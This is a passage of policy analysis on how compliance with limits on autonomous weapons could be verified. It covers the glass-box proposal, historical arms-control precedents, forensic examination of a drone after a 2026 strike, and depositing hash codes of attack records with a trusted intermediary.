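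A rule can still be useful without reliable verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has any compliance measures. For landmines and cluster munitions, a monitor run by non-governmental organisations does much of the checking. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they could offer a much larger military advantage. An autonomous wingman that reacts several seconds faster than its opponent might decide a battle, which a blinding laser rarely does.

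Governments can also use doubts about verification as an excuse, which Altmann says has happened in arms control before. His example of how much verification can matter is the nuclear test ban treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999 after a debate partly about verification. The government then asked the National Academies, its science advisers, to study the technical questions. They published reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. A working glass box might therefore persuade few governments that want to keep the option of autonomous attack.

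The technical case is also unfinished. Gubrud and Altmann published their sketch in 2013, and in 2024 Altmann still listed developing and testing the glass boxes as future work. He suggested starting with simulations and then testing hardware together with governments, as Britain and Norway did when they studied how to verify nuclear disarmament. Without such tests, the scheme remains plausible but unproven, particularly for a fighter and a wingman under jamming.

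Investigators can sometimes learn how a drone selected its target without the attacker's cooperation. After the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. Outlook India reports that they identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and software that appeared to select the target by visual recognition. The software is better evidence of this than the processor, but the finding depended on wreckage that survived the attack, and it came from one side in the war. Investigators can also more easily establish from a drone's computer that software selected the target than that a person in another aircraft made a careful decision.

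States could begin to support such a claim before any treaty requires it. The draft US defence bill of June 2026 would make the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Altmann suggests that states could voluntarily give the hash codes of their attack records to a trusted intermediary, which would later confirm that a released record was authentic. If a state deposited a code at the time of every attack, it couldn't wait to see which attacks became controversial before choosing which codes to deposit. It could still refuse to release the record of a disputed attack, but everyone would know it existed.
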